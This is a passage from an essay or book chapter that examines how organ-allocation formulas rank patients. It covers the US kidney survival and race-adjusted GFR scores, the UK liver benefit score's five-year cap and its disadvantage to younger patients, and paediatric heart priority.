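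Next the program estimates how long each adult would live after a transplant, using age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. For someone without diabetes, the formula is:

score = 0.047 × (years of age above 25) + 0.398 if there was an earlier transplant + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.130 if not on dialysis

Higher scores mean a shorter expected life. Diabetes adds 1.262, as much as 27 years of age, and slightly reduces the effect of the other facts. The program again converts the result into a percentile, this time among everyone on the waiting list. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) works through three patients:

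| Age | Years on dialysis | Diabetes | Earlier transplant | Score | Percentile | In the top fifth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.6 | 5.1 | No | Yes | 0.97 | 9 | Yes |
| 52.9 | 0 | No | No | 1.44 | 18 | Yes |
| 22.5 | 6.9 | Yes | Yes | 1.87 | 32 | No |

The 52-year-old qualifies and the 22-year-old with diabetes does not, so the score measures more than youth. But age alone can still exclude someone. A 65-year-old without diabetes, dialysis or an earlier transplant scores 0.047 × 40 + 0.130, or 2.01, which is worse than the third patient's score. The law had stopped the committee from ranking patients directly by age, but the survival formula restored much of that ranking for the best kidneys. Calabresi's insurers similarly found substitutes for race when they were forbidden to charge by it. In this case, though, age does help predict survival, and the network told patients that younger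 people tend to score better.

Finally, the program matches patients to kidneys. For a kidney in the best fifth, adults in the top fifth for expected survival come ahead of other adults in the same area, but not ahead of every patient. In the 2012 proposal, they ranked behind patients whose immune systems would reject nearly every donor, certain patients with a perfect tissue match, people who had once donated an organ, and local children. For the remaining four-fifths of kidneys, the program does not use the survival score.

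Within each group, patients rank by points. Each year of waiting earns one point, and waiting time now starts when dialysis begins, even if the patient joined the list much later. Patients who are hard to match earn extra points. Someone whose immune system would reject 98 percent of donors receives 24.4 points, the equivalent of more than 24 years of waiting, and someone who would reject virtually all of them receives 202.1. The extra points compensate for how rarely these patients receive compatible offers. In 2010 they received 0.09 a year, while patients with no such difficulty received about 17.

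Replacing LYFT with the four-fact score also changed the goal. LYFT subtracted the years a patient was expected to live on dialysis, and the new score doesn't. For the best kidneys, OPTN therefore favoured people who were expected to live longest with a transplant, whether or not the transplant extended their lives the most. OPTN stated this change openly but presented it as part of a simplification.

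The choice affects how large the rule's advantage looks. In 2012 the network projected that the new rule would add 8,380 years of life annually. To get this figure, it multiplied the number of transplants by the median years of life after surgery, which rose from 11.82 to 12.73 in the simulation. However, some of the new recipients would also have lived longer without a transplant. The years gained over staying on the waiting list rose only from 5.01 to 5.27 per transplant, which comes to about 2,100 extra years annually by the same multiplication. The network published the figures for both calculations but put the larger result in its summary.

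The survival score is also a fairly weak predictor. Given two recipients, it correctly picks the one who will live longer about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding all other available information raises this only to about 72 percent. The network therefore uses the score to divide patients into two broad groups rather than rank them individually. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but patients just outside the top fifth lose priority because of differences the score can barely measure. In *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of 127 articles about American organ scores, Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked for a better justification of the 20 percent threshold. The committee had chosen the threshold as a compromise that left the order for most kidneys largely unchanged, and said later versions could extend it.

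### Effects by race and age

After 2014, the gap between Black and white patients on the list in their monthly chance of receiving a kidney narrowed considerably. Robinson attributes this mainly to counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped people whose doctors had referred them late. Several other parts of the rule changed on the same day, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the cause, but patients with years of previously uncounted dialysis gained points immediately.

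The effects on adults of different ages look modest. In a monitoring report covering six months, patients in the top fifth received transplants at a rate of 0.20 per year of active waiting, compared with 0.17 for everyone else. Simulations had forecast that children would keep their existing access. *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation* (Engen and Barletta, 2026) reports that the rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for children overall but fell by almost 19 percent for those under five. Children under six now have a median wait of 4.2 years, about twice that of teenagers.

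Engen and Barletta examine another threshold, the eighteenth birthday. Patients whose hospitals list them before that day keep a child's priority until they receive a kidney, even well into adulthood. A patient listed at 17 has a 49.6 percent chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within three years, compared with 21.6 percent for a patient listed at 18. A teenager who starts dialysis at 17 but joins the list at 18 gets no priority as a child. This happened to 2,417 people between 2001 and 2022. Clinics can cause the delay, since children treated at for-profit dialysis centres were 21 percent less likely to get onto the list than those at nonprofit ones.

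A gradual rule could give infants the most priority and reduce it each year until it reached zero at 25. Engen and Barletta find good arguments for favoring the youngest children. Kidney failure does the most damage to growth and learning in small children, and their transplants last longest. But doctors could exploit a gradual rule by listing children earlier than necessary, which would help families with good access to care. The case is weaker for young adults, because transplants fail most often at ages 17 to 21, and extra priority for them would disadvantage older adults, whom age-discrimination law protects. A fixed birthday excludes someone who misses the deadline by a day, but it is easier for families to understand and for auditors to check.

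### Who took part, and what the delay cost

Robinson presents the kidney rule as a relatively good example of how to govern software used to make moral decisions. Drafts were public, an outside registry simulated their effects, and anyone could comment. Patients, donors and their relatives must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the network's board. He believes these arrangements changed the outcome, because hearing from people like Grawe persuaded the transplant community to reject maximizing extra years of life as the only goal. The community then argued about how to gain some years without badly reducing any group's chances of a transplant.

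The timing suggests that no single speech was decisive. The network was still circulating LYFT in September 2008, about 19 months after Dallas, and held another forum about it in January 2009. Age matching ended because of legal advice, although Grawe's argument also supported ending it. Public participation probably did the most to rule out the extreme version, while the committee kept control of details such as the 20 percent threshold and the four facts in the survival score.

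Taking part required time and knowledge. Hundreds of people came to Dallas, but most of those Robinson describes worked in transplantation or had personal experience of it. He writes that the patients who can attend a meeting on a Tuesday evening are likely to be those with better care and more money. People who never reached the waiting list had the least chance of being heard. The rules were published, but Robinson could not follow them from the documents alone and needed to talk to insiders. According to Stanford HAI, he had interviewed ten experts by 2020, including the surgeon who chaired the committee. Such experts know the process best but also have reason to think well of it.

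Robinson describes people who were "sort of worn down" until they could accept a compromise they had helped to make, but he doesn't claim that everyone ended up agreeing. In his view, a number can act as a "moral anesthetic" that keeps everyone from facing the fact that some patients will die. He thinks this is sometimes useful, because officials still have to act when no option is fully acceptable. The kidney case only partly supports this view. The final score may have kept the people who apply it from facing those deaths, but its designers had spent years discussing how it would affect older patients.

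If the simulation was right, each year without the new rule meant about 2,100 fewer years of life by the stricter count, though the network could not have adopted the 2014 rule in 2004 because nobody had designed it yet. The clearest avoidable loss came from the delay in counting dialysis time toward waiting time. The board approved a trial of this change in November 2004, and three regions later joined, but patients elsewhere had to wait until 2014. The change needed no survival model and attracted little of the controversy over age. The network kept it in the same package as the disputed parts, which postponed help for patients whose waiting time had been counted unfairly under the old rule.

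A decade of discussion also left geography almost untouched. The old rules offered organs first within fixed local zones, and the median wait for a kidney was more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who needed a lung, sued because lungs from a donor a short distance away in New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient there. Within days, legal pressure forced the network to replace the lung zones with circles around each donor's hospital. The network later adopted circles of 250 nautical miles for kidneys. Robinson concludes that debating one part of an algorithm can draw attention away from the rest.

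### The kidney-function equation

The debate had missed another choice in how waiting time was counted. An adult on the list who is not yet on dialysis can begin to collect waiting time once their glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is 20 or less. GFR measures how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Doctors usually estimate it from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. For years, common equations also raised the estimate for Black patients (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). A Black patient therefore appeared healthier than a white patient with identical test results.

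One widely used version was the CKD-EPI equation of 2009. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was:

GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 50-year-old man on the list with a creatinine level of 3.6, dividing the level by 0.9 gives 4, and raising 4 to the power −1.209 gives 0.187. The age term is 0.704. Multiplying 141 by these two numbers gives a GFR of 18.6, which is low enough for a white man to start collecting waiting time. If the man is Black, the last step raises the estimate to 21.5, which is too high for him to start.

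A Black patient's race-adjusted GFR reaches 20 only when his unadjusted GFR has fallen to about 17.3. If his unadjusted GFR drops by two units a year, he starts accruing waiting time about 16 months later than a white patient whose kidneys are failing at the same rate. Under the 2014 rule, this delay would put him about 1.4 allocation points behind, even though the program never uses his race when it ranks him.

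Nothing suggests that the committee intended this. It had listed fairer access for minority patients among its aims. Its 2012 proposal set the GFR threshold but didn't specify an equation, so hospitals and laboratories supplied each patient's figure. The choice of equation was hard to find because the published allocation rule showed only the number 20. In September 2026, Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reported that UNOS was seeking dismissal of a proposed class action by arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function. That argument may help settle who is liable for the waiting time patients lost.

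The network banned race-based equations from July 27, 2022. The ban did not restore waiting time that patients had already lost, so in December the board unanimously approved a correction, set out in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. From January 5, 2023, hospitals had a year to identify Black patients whose waiting time had started late because of the race adjustment and ask the network to backdate it. CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, reports that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings were corrected over the following year.

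By June 2025 more than 21,000 people had received a waiting-time adjustment, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to Epocrates' summary of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Boston Medical Center, where one of the researchers works, says the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The change in any one person's chances is small, but it came from correcting a single input. The policy could not help people whom the old equation had kept off the list or who had died while waiting.

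The formula for grading donor kidneys also included race, and in this case anyone could see it. The 2012 proposal listed a coefficient of 0.179 for Black donors, which raised the estimated risk of failure by about 20 percent. Under the published formula, a kidney from a 36-year-old Black donor received the same grade as one from an otherwise identical 50-year-old donor of another race. One study that Dale and colleagues reviewed found that deleting the race term reduced the model's accuracy only from 0.640 to 0.639, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Publication let critics find and test the race term, but the formula stayed in use for almost ten years before the network removed the term on October 31, 2024.

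### A single points score

Dale and colleagues also found that the American scores pursue different goals for different organs. Livers go mainly to the patients most likely to die without one, whereas Britain's liver score ranks patients by benefit. The American kidney rule favours long survival when allocating the best kidneys, and lung allocation has combined both goals. Different organs may justify different priorities, since dialysis can keep a kidney patient alive and most liver patients have no comparable treatment. But Dale and colleagues found that the reasons were often unstated and officials tended to treat accurate prediction as sufficient justification for a score. They recommend keeping predictions separate from the decision about how much each one should count.

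The network's newer system, *continuous distribution*, moves in that direction. Instead of sorting patients into groups and ranking them within each group, it gives everyone a total out of 100 points. Lungs came first, in March 2023, with these published weights:

| What the lung score counts | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
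| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make matching difficult | 15 |
| Distance and ease of transport | 10 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 |

The new lung score also counts survival over the five years after surgery, up from one year in the previous score. Dale and colleagues cite one explanation for the old limit, which is that regulators and hospitals commonly judged transplant programmes on one-year survival. On that explanation, an administrative practice helped to decide which years of survival counted towards a patient's score.

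To set the weights, the lung committee surveyed patients, professionals and other members of the public with a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compared two goals at a time and said which mattered more, and by how much. If someone considers urgency three times as important as distance, and these are the only two goals, urgency gets a weight of 75 percent and distance 25. With more goals, the method finds the set of weights that best fits all the comparisons. The committee used the answers as guidance and settled the final numbers after studying simulations. (Researchers have since proposed having machines learn such weights from people's choices in individual cases.)

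The survey makes the tradeoff more explicit than a rule made of separate groups does, but its questions are harder than they appear. Someone can say that urgency matters more than youth without knowing how the program will convert either into points. Every child receives all 20 points for being under 18, while an adult must be close to death to receive most of the 25 points for urgency. Youth can therefore count for more in practice than its smaller weight suggests. Showing people pairs of patients and how each set of weights would rank them would test their views more directly.

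The kidney committee was preparing its own version when the federal government paused all new work on continuous distribution in July 2025. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, announced the pause in *Modernization in Action* (2025). The agency wanted the network to deal first with organs that were going to patients outside the ranked order.

### Kidneys offered out of order

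An organ procurement organisation sometimes stops working down the list and offers a kidney directly to a hospital it expects to accept. It usually does this to save the organ, because a kidney deteriorates while hospitals consider it, and one that many hospitals have refused may be discarded.

Out-of-sequence kidney transplants used to be rare. In 2020 there were 342, or 2 percent of kidney transplants from deceased donors. By 2023 there were 2,927, or 16 percent, according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). HCPLive (2026) reports 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 percent. The true numbers may be higher, since *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* argues that inconsistent record-keeping conceals some cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ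 transplant network* reported that a federal dashboard put the rate across all organs at 15.2 percent in June 2025.

HCPLive reports that the median position at which procurement organisations left the list also fell, from 393rd to 28th, so it is hard to describe leaving the list as a last resort after everyone has refused. The share of kidneys thrown away rose by 6.8 percent between 2020 and 2023, although it might have risen further if the organisations had kept to the list. The study that Hooper Lundy summarises found significant socioeconomic differences in who received the kidneys allocated out of order.

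The decade of public argument over the allocation rules has little effect on these transplants. The network can publish the survival formula, restore a Black patient's lost waiting time and give a child priority, but none of these measures helps a patient whom the procurement organisation skips. The decision about who receives the kidney passes to staff who choose a hospital, usually under time pressure, and the skipped patient is unlikely to know about the missed offer. Even if staff do not favour a particular kind of patient, they may call the hospitals that accept quickly, which benefits those hospitals' patients.

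Requiring staff to follow the list's order again could waste kidneys if the list really is too slow, so a public rule for when they may depart from it might be a better remedy. By March 2026 a working group had begun planning how to put its recommendations into practice. OPTN (2026) recorded no restart of the kidney score at that month's board meeting, although changes to the lung score were proceeding in phases. Patient groups were unhappy about those changes too. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that officials appeared to have overridden the lung committee's unanimous advice, and asked them to explain how they had used the evidence. The board could not hold formal votes at the March meeting because the death of one member, a transplant recipient, had left it with fewer patient and donor representatives than the law requires.

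## The United Kingdom score for allocating donor livers

The United Kingdom adopted the kind of rule for livers that the American kidney committee had considered and dropped for kidneys. Since March 20, 2018, a computer program has ranked most adults on the waiting list by an estimate of how much life a transplant would add. But the program counts only the next five years, and that limit is a major reason patients in their twenties and thirties have waited longer than patients over sixty.

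### How the score ranks patients

Under the old system, each donated liver went to a transplant centre based on geographic zones, and the centre chose among its own patients by need. Doctors measured need with UKELD, a severity score based on a few blood tests. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, then began matching livers with named patients across the whole country and, at the same time, ranking those patients by a new Transplant Benefit Score. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, its public description of the change, it said it expected donated livers to add more years of life and fewer patients to die waiting.

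The program uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age, type of disease and severity, and seven about the donor, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. From these, one statistical model estimates how long the patient would live without a transplant, and a second estimates how long the same patient would live with this particular liver. The score is the difference:

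score = expected days of life with the liver − expected days of life without a transplant

Both estimates stop at five years, or 1,826 days, so a patient who is certain to survive that long gets the same estimate whether they would live six years or forty. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if the doctors decline it, the offer passes to the next patient.

The score is used for only some donated livers. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that about half of donated livers come from people whose hearts had stopped before donation. Those livers go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Children, people whose livers have suddenly failed and people who need several organs are on separate lists.

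Other adults have conditions for which the program does not estimate benefit, so it ranks them by waiting time instead. A random draw sends one liver in ten to their queue. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the draw gave them 491 of 4,910 livers between March 2018 and September 2025. That is close to the group's share of new adult patients, but somebody still had to decide that the group should receive livers in proportion to that share.

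### What the five-year horizon does

The best evidence on the horizon comes from the liver transplant unit in Edinburgh. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, began with 2,093 patients who had attended the unit with chronic liver disease since 2002. They kept the 1,808 who had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, combined those records with representative synthetic data, and calculated the scores. By the usual blood-test measures the older and younger patients were equally ill, with a median UKELD of 56 in both groups. But the predictions differed greatly:

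| Age | Median days without a transplant | Median days with one | Difference | Reported median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,336 | 1,317 |
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 712 | 706 |

The last two columns differ slightly because the difference between two medians is not exactly the median of the individual differences. By either measure, the older patients seem to benefit almost twice as much. The two groups' scores overlapped little, since three-quarters of the younger patients scored 1,095 or less and three-quarters of the older ones scored 1,116 or more.

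Of the 624-day gap between the two differences, 598 days come from the estimate of survival without a transplant and only 26 from the estimate of survival with one. The program predicts that, with a transplant, the typical patient of either age will live a little over four of the five years it counts.

The computer scientists Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why the second model matters so little in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* About 85 percent of recipients survive for five years, so with the cap in place almost everyone has the same expected survival after surgery. As a result, the score comes close to measuring need, although officials introduced it to measure benefit.

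The twenty-year figures below are hypothetical and only show what would change if the program counted twenty years instead of five. The five-year figures come from the study, converted to years.

| Horizon | Age | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60 or over | 0.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 5 years | 25 to 49 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 20 years (hypothetical) | 60 or over | 1 | 11 | 10 |
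| 20 years (hypothetical) | 25 to 49 | 4 | 16 | 12 |

The younger group now comes first, although nobody's illness has changed. The same thing happened with the three patients competing for one organ, where the benefit rule ranked P first at five years and R first over whole lifetimes.

A longer horizon would not guarantee this result. If the younger patients would live 6 of the 20 years without a transplant and 15 with one, they would gain 9 years and the older patients would still rank higher. Better data could show which set of figures is more accurate.

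The designers said they chose five years because data for that period "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. The lack of longer follow-up is a good reason to distrust a twenty-year prediction, but stopping at five years counts every later year as zero, which is a poor estimate for a 30-year-old with about an 85 percent chance of surviving those five years. The designers could have used a rough estimate of the later years, or kept the cap and told patients plainly that it favoured older people.

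There is still a reasonable argument for putting older patients first, because the model estimates that a typical older patient will die within nine months, while a typical younger one has more than two years and will probably live until another liver becomes available. But new older patients keep joining the list, so a younger patient can be passed over for each of them in turn.

Attia and colleagues also found cases that are hard to defend on grounds of need. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while still too well to qualify for the list, which requires a UKELD of at least 49. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates a highly urgent case, to reach such a score. The American and continental European severity scores that the researchers used for comparison did not give priority by age.

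The 861-day figure may also be wrong. Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list records could distort the predictions. Researchers can investigate that part of the young patients' complaint, but the patients' objection to the five-year limit would remain even if every prediction were perfect.

### An early warning

A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In comments that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group said a five-year cap would understate how much younger patients gain. It noted that children and small adults had priority for small livers, while young adults would have to compete with everyone else. It also said a long wait is especially harmful to people starting careers and families, and that younger patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives".

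Officials kept the cap in 2018 and again when they revised the score in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the cap's effect was. They note that the developers' 2024 paper lists the five-year cap among the scheme's limitations but does not mention its effect on younger patients.

The evidence doesn't suggest deliberate concealment. When the scheme launched, the website of PSC Support, a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts, told patients to expect a letter about it and listed age among the factors in the score. The five-year limit was also public. But a patient who read that age was a factor, and that livers would go to those most likely to benefit, could reasonably have assumed that being young would help. A patient group had told the people responsible what the limit would do, so they had not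 simply overlooked its effect.

Narayanan and colleagues think the public information had the wrong emphasis. Officials listed the 28 inputs prominently, although the target, meaning what the program predicts, often matters more for fairness. To check for bias, it was more useful to ask what the program predicted, and over how many years, than to ask why it considered age at all.

### Why cancer patients ranked low

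The score also contained an ordinary mistake. Its developers had built separate models for patients with and without liver cancer because the data came from two sources. For otherwise identical patients, the program predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. This lowered the predicted benefit of a transplant for patients with cancer, so they rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years.

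Each model could look reasonable to someone reading its weights. The absurdity appeared only when researchers switched an imaginary patient's diagnosis from no cancer to cancer and compared the predictions. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the original data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. They recall a similar case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care.

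NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates on October 4, 2022. In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues described the fault in a Lancet letter, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. According to a published reply, which a reader pointed to in a comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, younger patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might justify giving some of them lower priority, but it does not make it plausible that getting cancer lengthens a patient's life.

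Other problems were easier to fix. In September 2019, while updating its kidney and pancreas schemes, NHS Blood and Transplant accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver program that altered how many named patients appeared in the ranking. It removed the change eight days later. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, by setting that factor to zero.

An error that contradicts common sense is easier to act on than a setting that works as its designers specified. Correcting the cancer fault required no change in the scheme's goal, since nobody wanted the program to predict that cancer prolongs life. The same revision kept the five-year horizon, even though the horizon affected far more people.

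### Sarah Meredith's search for an explanation

Sarah Meredith joined the waiting list in July 2021 with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. She moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital. Two years later, aged 31, she told BBC News that she was in pain every day and that her greatest worry was her family watching her "slowly die".

The Financial Times reported in November 2023 on her attempts to find out how the system had ranked her. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she learned of the score by accident, and her liver doctors did not know even the basics of how it worked. When she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal against it.

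Eventually Meredith found a web calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who was one of Attia's co-authors. She used it to see how strongly the score favoured older patients. Her experience supports the conclusion of Narayanan and colleagues that people can understand how a complicated formula behaves without understanding its workings, especially when they care about only one case. But a patient who learns from the calculator that her score would rise if she were older still has no way to learn from it that someone decided to stop counting after five years.

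Other younger patients also waited longer than older ones. Before the scheme began, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By August 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill" they were. The Edinburgh results suggest this is slightly overstated, since some younger patients could qualify if their disease was very severe.

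Trivedi and the transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton also argued that younger patients were often born with liver disease or developed it early, whereas many older patients had damaged their livers by drinking or through other choices. This argument about responsibility is separate from the complaint about the five-year cap. It would count against a 35-year-old who drank heavily and in favour of a 65-year-old with an inherited illness. A committee that applied it would be judging how people had lived, much as the Seattle committee did.

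Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, replied to critics that any adjustment to favour one group would disadvantage another. This is true when the number of livers is fixed, but it is equally true of the original decision to count five years, so it is no reason to prefer the existing score.

### Fewer deaths, but why?

The main defence of the scheme is that it saved lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by the scheme's designers Allen, Taylor and colleagues, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. It also found that patients lived longer after joining the list and that survival after surgery did not get worse. Attia and colleagues criticise the scheme but accept that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates became equal across ages.

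Equal death rates are an achievement for anyone who thinks every patient on the list should face the same risk. For someone who cares about the number of years lost, a fair system might give younger patients a lower risk of dying than older ones, because a death at 30 usually means more lost years than a death at 65.

The improvement also looks less certain over a longer period. In the ninety-month review, NHS Blood and Transplant followed successive yearly groups of adults and recorded how many died or became too ill to stay on the list:

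| Time since joining the list | Yearly groups before the scheme | Yearly groups since |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
| Two years | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

Some groups did much better than before, and at least one did slightly worse. The pandemic disrupted transplants during these years, and both donors and patients may have changed, so the figures are not enough to conclude that the scheme stopped working or that there was a lasting gain.

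It is unclear how much of the early fall was due to the score, because national sharing began on the same day. Under the old zones, a very sick patient could die in one region while a healthier patient elsewhere received a liver. A national list would have reduced such deaths even if doctors had continued to rank patients by UKELD. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, a better measure of need, or both explain the fall.

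Allen and colleagues, who designed the score, ran simulations on patient records they had not used to build the models. They compared ranking patients by survival without a transplant, by survival with one, and by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference gave the best results when deaths and years of life were considered together. This supports their choice among the three, but it does not show that the score, rather than national sharing, deserves the credit. Simulating a national list ranked by the old UKELD score would test that better.

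The score directs only a little over a third of British liver transplants from deceased donors. Surgeons performed 6,623 of these transplants between March 2018 and September 2025, and 2,389 used livers offered through the score. The second figure leaves out the first wave of Covid-19. Many of the other livers went to emergency patients or children, or came from donors whose hearts had stopped. Transplant centres allocate livers from those donors themselves.

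The scheme as a whole therefore probably prevented deaths in its early years, but how much the score contributed is unknown. Even if all of the benefit came from the score, that would not justify the five-year horizon, because NHS Blood and Transplant could have shared livers nationally and ranked patients using a longer horizon.

The service's spokespeople were inconsistent about the goal. Officials had publicly promised more years of life, which is a benefit goal. When the BBC asked about younger patients in 2023, chief nurse Olive McGowan said that the service had to prevent deaths on the list and "transplant those who are most in need". Her answer described how the program worked in practice more accurately than the announced goal did.

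### The official review

NHS Blood and Transplant then put the choice of goal to the public in a review that surveyed patients, families and staff on whether the scheme should continue. The British Liver Trust published an explanation to help people answer the survey, with arguments for and against need, utility and benefit. The Trust said all three were important but could not count equally because "they would each pick a different person".

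According to the explanation, need is easy to understand, and most national schemes use it. Utility depends on long-term survival, which doctors find hard to predict, and benefit is the hardest of the three to measure.

This was a much more open account of the choice than patients had received before. It mentioned the five-year limit, but its list of objections to ranking by benefit left out the limit's effect on younger people, which had caused most of the argument. A member of the public could have chosen "benefit" to save the most years of life without realising that the existing score ignored most of the years a young patient stood to gain.

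Seven patient groups raised the point in a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They argued that longer records were now available and that the service should consider giving more weight to years beyond the fifth. They also wanted independent experts to check the calculation and quality of life to count in the score. The score treats a day of severe illness as equal to a day of good health, and several patients described years on the list in which they could not work or, in one case, sleep. One, who received a transplant at 27, had made plans for suicide.

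Counting quality of life would bring in another value judgment. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting years of life for their quality can lower the priority of disabled people. The patient groups asked only for recognition that patients whose lives on the waiting list are very bad have a stronger need for a transplant. Much would depend on whether a new score raised a patient's priority for poor health before surgery or lowered it for poor health afterwards.

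The review committee presented draft recommendations at two public webinars on September 23, 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft, describes the main ones:

- a score based on need, with quality of life and further clinical facts added to UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- an appeals process for patients and a calculator that shows their scores
- a simpler system that officials can change quickly, with extra points for certain diagnoses

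A score based on need would change the goal of allocation, even if it also brought technical improvements. Removing age from the score would also differ from lengthening its horizon. The five-year score favours older patients, while one that counted whole lifetimes would probably favour younger ones. A severity score without age would treat two equally ill patients alike, which may be easier to defend in public. But if older patients die sooner at the same level of severity, more of them could die waiting.

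The recommendations would let a patient in Meredith's position look up her score and challenge it. PSC Support argued that an appeals process could not work unless patients could see and understand their scores. It also wanted centres to keep choosing who receives the livers outside the national scheme until the new system had proved fair. Some doctors had used that freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantaged, although outsiders cannot easily check how they chose.

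The committee had finished its work by the end of 2025. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the review's implementation. Rowe had co-written both the Edinburgh study and the Lancet letter. Doug Thorburn, one of the designers' co-authors, had worked on the review, so people from both sides of the dispute have worked on replacing the score.

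At the start of 2026, the recommendations had not yet been carried out, and the bulletin gave no date for a new score. NHS Blood and Transplant said that its statisticians were helping to evaluate and implement the changes. There is some reason for concern about the delay, because PSC Support, citing the review, complained that the service had gone more than five years without making some agreed adjustments to the old scheme.

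### Children and adult donor hearts

The rules for heart transplants, by contrast, used age openly. NHS Blood and Transplant offered a heart from a brain-dead donor aged 16 or over first to adults in the two most urgent categories, then to urgent children and small adults. The policy used no prediction model, so anyone who read it could see that these adults ranked ahead of children.

In July 2025 a working group that included doctors, transplant recipients and a recipient's mother recommended considering a change to how donor hearts are allocated. Its report, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025), found that 19 percent of children listed for an urgent transplant had died within a year, compared with 12 percent of adults. Giving older children more adult hearts could also leave more small hearts for younger children.

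The group also gave a moral reason. Its members thought the public might want children to come before adults where the law allowed it, and they believed that using age was lawful if it was clinically justified. But they rejected as unfair a version that would have put urgent children ahead of adults in the most urgent category. They also advised modelling the alternatives first, since a new order could mean longer journeys for hearts and worse results for adults.

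On December 2, 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that, from the following week, children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that young patients will often be at the top of the list and that the service expects child heart transplants to rise by a third. Doctors, families and members of parliament had pressed for the change.

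The rule's visibility did not lead to a quick correction. NHS Blood and Transplant had already reported in *Nearly a quarter of children waiting for an organ transplant* (2019) that children waited more than two and a half times as long as adults for an urgent heart. It attributed the gap to the difficulty of finding a heart of the right size, and asked families to talk about donation.

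## Ventilator triage protocols in the Covid-19 pandemic

In March 2020, American hospitals feared that within weeks they would have more Covid-19 patients than ventilators. Many adopted written protocols for such a shortage, known as *crisis standards of care*. Hospitals usually treat patients in the order they arrive, but these protocols ranked them by their chance of survival. Most protocols estimated that chance with an existing score of organ failure. The score predicted Covid-19 deaths poorly, and it counted long-standing kidney disease as though the patient's kidneys had just failed.

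The physician Douglas White developed a triage protocol at the University of Pittsburgh. Suresh reported in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?* that hundreds of hospitals had adopted it or were adopting it.

### How the Pittsburgh policy ranked patients

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) covered everyone who needed intensive care during a declared emergency, with or without Covid-19. A triage officer who was not treating the patient would calculate a priority score from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest scores would receive care first.

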